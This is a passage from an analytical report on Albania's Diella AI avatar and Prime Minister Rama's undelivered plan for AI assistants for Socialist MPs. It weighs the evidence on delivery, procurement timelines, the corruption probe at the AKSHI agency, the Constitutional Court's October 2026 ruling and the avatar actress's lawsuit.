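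Surprisingly few people objected to giving the assistants only to Socialists. Most outlets reported this as fact without comment. Miller mentions opposition fears that the tools could monitor political activity, but names nobody, and the article's other errors make it hard to rely on. The Democrats regarded Diella as unconstitutional, which may be one reason for the silence, since they could hardly demand 57 more assistants. The government has not publicly defended a Socialist-only scheme or confirmed that it intended one.

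Nikolic also objects to the imagery. He argues that presenting software as a woman in traditional costume makes it look like care and service rather than control, and makes its opponents look "anti-modern". The pregnancy, he says, adds a "digital mother" and makes members seem like infants who depend on an algorithm. This is persuasive, and the transcript contains more evidence for it than Nikolic uses. Rama introduced Diella to Aslan as "a very beautiful woman from Albania" and called it his daughter before announcing that it was pregnant. Nikolic also claims that the metaphor presents political conflict as something "a neutral machine" can process. This is less convincing, because Rama was offering his members help with counterattacks.

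Anila Bisha, the actress behind the avatar, accused the government of "exploitation" in February 2026, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis (2026). She objected to the use of her image for a "minister", and the report does not connect her complaint to the pregnancy joke. Rama has defended giving Diella a face, a voice and a name as a way of bringing AI into government, but he has not publicly answered criticism of the pregnancy announcement.

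## What had been delivered by December 2026

By early December 2026, more than a year after the Berlin announcement, no known news report described a launch of the 83 assistants or an MP using one, so a public launch is unlikely to have happened. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that neither AKSHI nor Microsoft had built a prototype, because developers can work on software for months without telling journalists.

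### What would count as delivery

A contract or a line in the state budget would show that somebody had set money aside for the assistants. The lack of one would not prove that nobody had. If the assistants are only extra accounts on the platform Diella already uses, AKSHI might be able to pay for them under an existing agreement. Small contracts also often get no news coverage, so establishing whether anyone has paid for the work would require a search of AKSHI's procurement records and parliament's accounts.

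A statement from AKSHI or, especially, from parliament would be better evidence. If parliament's administration had agreed to supply live sound from the chamber, the plan would have moved beyond the prime minister's office.

A demonstration would have to be less staged than Diella's earlier appearances, a video in September 2025 and a partly scripted conversation in Berlin. A fair test would be easy to arrange. AKSHI could play twenty minutes of an old debate to an assistant in front of journalists, ask it who had mentioned a particular member and why, and check the answer against the recording.

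The most convincing evidence would be an MP describing what the assistant does on an ordinary day. Eighty-three MPs would be unlikely to use such a tool for long without anyone noticing, especially with an opposition in the same chamber that objects to Diella. Rama has also publicised Diella at every stage, including abilities it did not yet have, so he would have good reason to show a working assistant. The lack of public accounts is therefore fairly strong evidence against a general rollout, but weak evidence against a small trial, which the Socialist group could discuss at a closed meeting.

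Parliament's own transcription system would not count as delivery, even if it works perfectly, because there is no evidence connecting it to Diella. An MP pasting a transcript into a commercial chatbot and asking whether anyone mentioned him or her would not count either. That MP would already have a good part of what Rama promised, which may also weaken the case for the government to build its own version.

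### Rama's plans for Diella in 2026

Rama continued to talk about AI in 2026, but mostly about procurement and the civil service. The closest thing to the MPs' assistants came up at the government's second Innovation Forum, apparently held that year. *Forumi i Dytë i Inovacionit, zhvillimi i Inteligjencës Artificiale dhe transformimi teknologjik*, published by the Media and Information Agency, the government's press service, reports Rama as saying that the government had begun to integrate AI "modules" into the public administration, starting with the legal departments. He said they would be extended to every level to give officials highly qualified assistance.

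A ministry's legal department drafts or checks many of the texts that parliament later votes on. A module that compares a draft with EU law would do one of the jobs Rama gave the assistants, and AKSHI could presumably reuse much of it for MPs. But ministry officials work for the government and can spend hours on a paragraph, so they don't need software that follows a live debate or proposes a counterattack. Progress on the modules would therefore be little evidence of progress on those functions, which are the harder half of the plan.

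In the same speech, Rama said Albania needed to build a public cloud and national computing capacity so that businesses and universities could use state data safely. He also said a national AI programme was in preparation. Until Albania has its own cloud, the assistants would probably have to run on a company's servers, as Diella does. That is normal for government software, but it raises the question of whether the company could also read an MP's notes.

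Rama did set a deadline for the procurement project in Berlin, the end of 2026. On 17 November, six weeks before the deadline, he presented a new model in which a central body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, plans and carries out purchases for ministries. The government's text of the event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, quotes him as saying that "today we are ready to start work on building" the new electronic system. The system was therefore far from finished, and his statement is hard to reconcile with his description in Bochum of a system already under construction, unless he was counting the design work.

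In it, he said, Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, drawing on more than 40 public registers, so that companies would no longer have to collect certificates before making an offer. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. He described all of this in the future tense, except for saying that Diella "is being prepared" for the work.

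The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had already given a later date. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that she aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. The announcement is undated but seems to come from 2026, which would make the target autumn 2027. She spoke at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, the United Nations office that manages projects and purchasing, to give the Operator six months of technical support.

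The delay to procurement is only indirect evidence about the assistants. Rama treated procurement as one of his two main projects, so it would be a little surprising if a plan he mentioned almost in passing had been delivered first. But mistakes would matter less in a debate summary than in a tender, and a small team might build a rough version for a few members in only weeks.

Rama also announced a companion for Diella on 17 November. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* ("After Diella comes Gjon") quotes him as saying that Gjon, a second avatar with a common Albanian man's name, would appear soon and handle a number of procurement processes. Gazeta Shqip does not describe Gjon as one of Diella's "children", and his job is procurement rather than assisting MPs. As in Berlin, Rama gave planned software a name and a personality before anyone outside the government had seen it work.

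Rama's account of how much Diella would decide varied within a week. On 10 November he said in Paris that the aim was public procurement done entirely with AI, as Aleksi (2026) reported in *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* for the public broadcaster RTSH. In Tirana on 17 November he said that people would still make the decisions and that losing bidders could check the process by hand, page by page. The two statements are compatible if AI prepares every step and an official approves the result. But an official who approves hundreds of AI evaluations a month may stop reading them closely, so the quality of human review depends heavily on each official's caseload.

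Diella's abilities seem to have changed less than its reputation. In February 2026 it received an award at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 submissions, according to Shehu (2026), in the DW article *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. Shehu describes Diella as still technically a chatbot. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj, who had said much the same in October 2025, told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Nine months later RTSH was still using the title, crediting "Minister Diella" with presenting the new procurement model in a headline by Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

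### Berlin again, and a smaller Socialist group

Rama had joked that he would need 83 more screens if the organisers of the Berlin Global Dialogue invited him back. He returned to Berlin at least twice in 2026 for other events. *The Berlin Speech* (Matoshi, 2026) reports that on 16 June he was guest of honour at the annual conference of the Ost-Ausschuss, a German business association for trade with eastern Europe, where his assigned subject was Albania's European future. *Rama në Berlin për sigurinë e Europës* (Albanian Insider Agency, 2026) reports that in November Chancellor Friedrich Merz invited him to a meeting of the "Coalition of the Willing", a group of countries that support Ukraine. No known report places him at the 2026 Berlin Global Dialogue.

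The number 83 had also gone out of date. On 24 November the Socialist group in parliament shrank to 81 members after expelling Elisa Spiropali, according to Koha Jonë's *Grupi i PS shkon në 81 deputetë, Elisa Spiropali reagon pas përjashtimit* (2026). The Socialists still have a comfortable majority, and a developer could easily remove two accounts.

The expulsion shows why somebody would have to write rules for the assistants before handing them out. Spiropali remained a member of parliament. If the assistants belonged to the party group, an expelled member would presumably lose access, perhaps along with months of notes and draft speeches that former colleagues might be able to read. If they belonged to parliament, the member would keep the assistant, but refusing one to the opposition would then be hard to justify. Rama's remarks in Berlin are compatible with either arrangement.

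### The investigation at AKSHI

AKSHI, the agency most likely to build the assistants, has been under criminal investigation since at least December 2025. That month, Shehu reports, Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered precautionary measures, including house arrest, against senior AKSHI officials. SPAK, the special prosecution office for the same crimes, was investigating suspected corruption and abuse of office in tenders for digital infrastructure and services.

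The fullest account of the allegations comes from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarised its findings in August. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to force the withdrawal of appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

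No court had ruled on these allegations. As of August, prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had also charged two owners of technology companies. They had not indicted any of the four and were still investigating. Albanian prosecutors can charge a suspect while still gathering evidence and decide later whether to ask for a trial. IntelliNews does not quote a response from the accused.

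Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews, so the case is not evidence that anyone took a bribe over Diella or that its software is compromised. Neither IntelliNews nor Shehu links the investigation to the assistants' progress. The investigation may have slowed AKSHI, since an agency whose leaders are suspects could well become cautious about signing contracts, but AKSHI may equally have carried on under other managers.

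The investigation matters more for trust. Mark Marku, who teaches journalism at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that if a government introduces a system to remove human corruption from tenders, allegations against the institution that manages it will also affect the system's credibility. Beyond perception, an MP would have a good practical reason to ask for an independent audit before entrusting private notes to any agency, and even better reason when prosecutors have charged the agency's two most senior officials.

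The alleged kidnapping also shows a limit to Rama's argument for AI in procurement. Software that scored every bid fairly would not help a company owner whom criminals had frightened out of appealing, and it would help little if the same criminals had frightened competitors out of bidding.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The Constitutional Court ended the dispute over Diella's title, at least for now, on 8 October 2026. In a case brought by 39 Democratic Party lawmakers, it refused by a majority to annul parts of the president's September 2025 decrees on the appointment of the prime minister and the cabinet. The lawmakers argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers without any basis in the constitution or the law, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

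The court did not rule that an AI system may be a minister. It found that the case did not fit any of the procedures under which it could have examined the decrees:

- It can review legal rules, but it held that the disputed passages were not rules and had no constitutional effect of their own. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD* (2026) adds that they created no new ministry.
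- It can settle disputes between state powers, but these lawmakers did not have the standing to bring one.
- It can review whether a particular holder of a constitutional office is eligible for it, but it held that the case did not concern such a person.

Rama's side won, but the court's reasoning weakens the claim that Diella was a minister. If the decrees created no ministry and the case concerned no office-holder, then Diella probably never held the post in law.

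The court also called the case unprecedented and said more generally that the use of AI cannot change Albania's constitutional order or create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. The opposition could reasonably regard this as a partial victory, because it rules out the strongest version of what Rama promised for tenders in September 2025. His later insistence that people will decide is easier to reconcile with the court's statement.

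An assistant that summarises a debate and suggests a reply should be allowed under this principle, because the member keeps the power to speak and vote. That reasoning would not apply to software that cast votes, or tabled amendments in a member's name without approval. A member who followed the assistant's advice every time would still hold the power in law but hardly exercise it, and the court's statement does not clearly cover that case.

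The ruling also does not settle whether a government may use a public agency to supply political advice to its own party's MPs, or who may see the records. The opposition might struggle to get an answer from the same court. The opposition's challenge to Diella failed partly because the decrees contained no rule to review, and if AKSHI gave Socialist MPs a login, there might be no decree to challenge. The opposition would probably have a better chance under data protection law or parliament's rules of procedure.

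### Anila Bisha's lawsuit

Data protection is already at issue in a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actress behind the avatar. By her account, she signed a contract in December 2024 allowing the use of her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and nobody told her they would also be used for a minister. She is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the company that helped produce the avatar and Rama himself for €1 million in damages, Shehu reports, and in February 2026 she asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness until it ruled. The government says the claim has no basis. If the assistants used Diella's face and voice, they would raise the same question about the limits of her contract.
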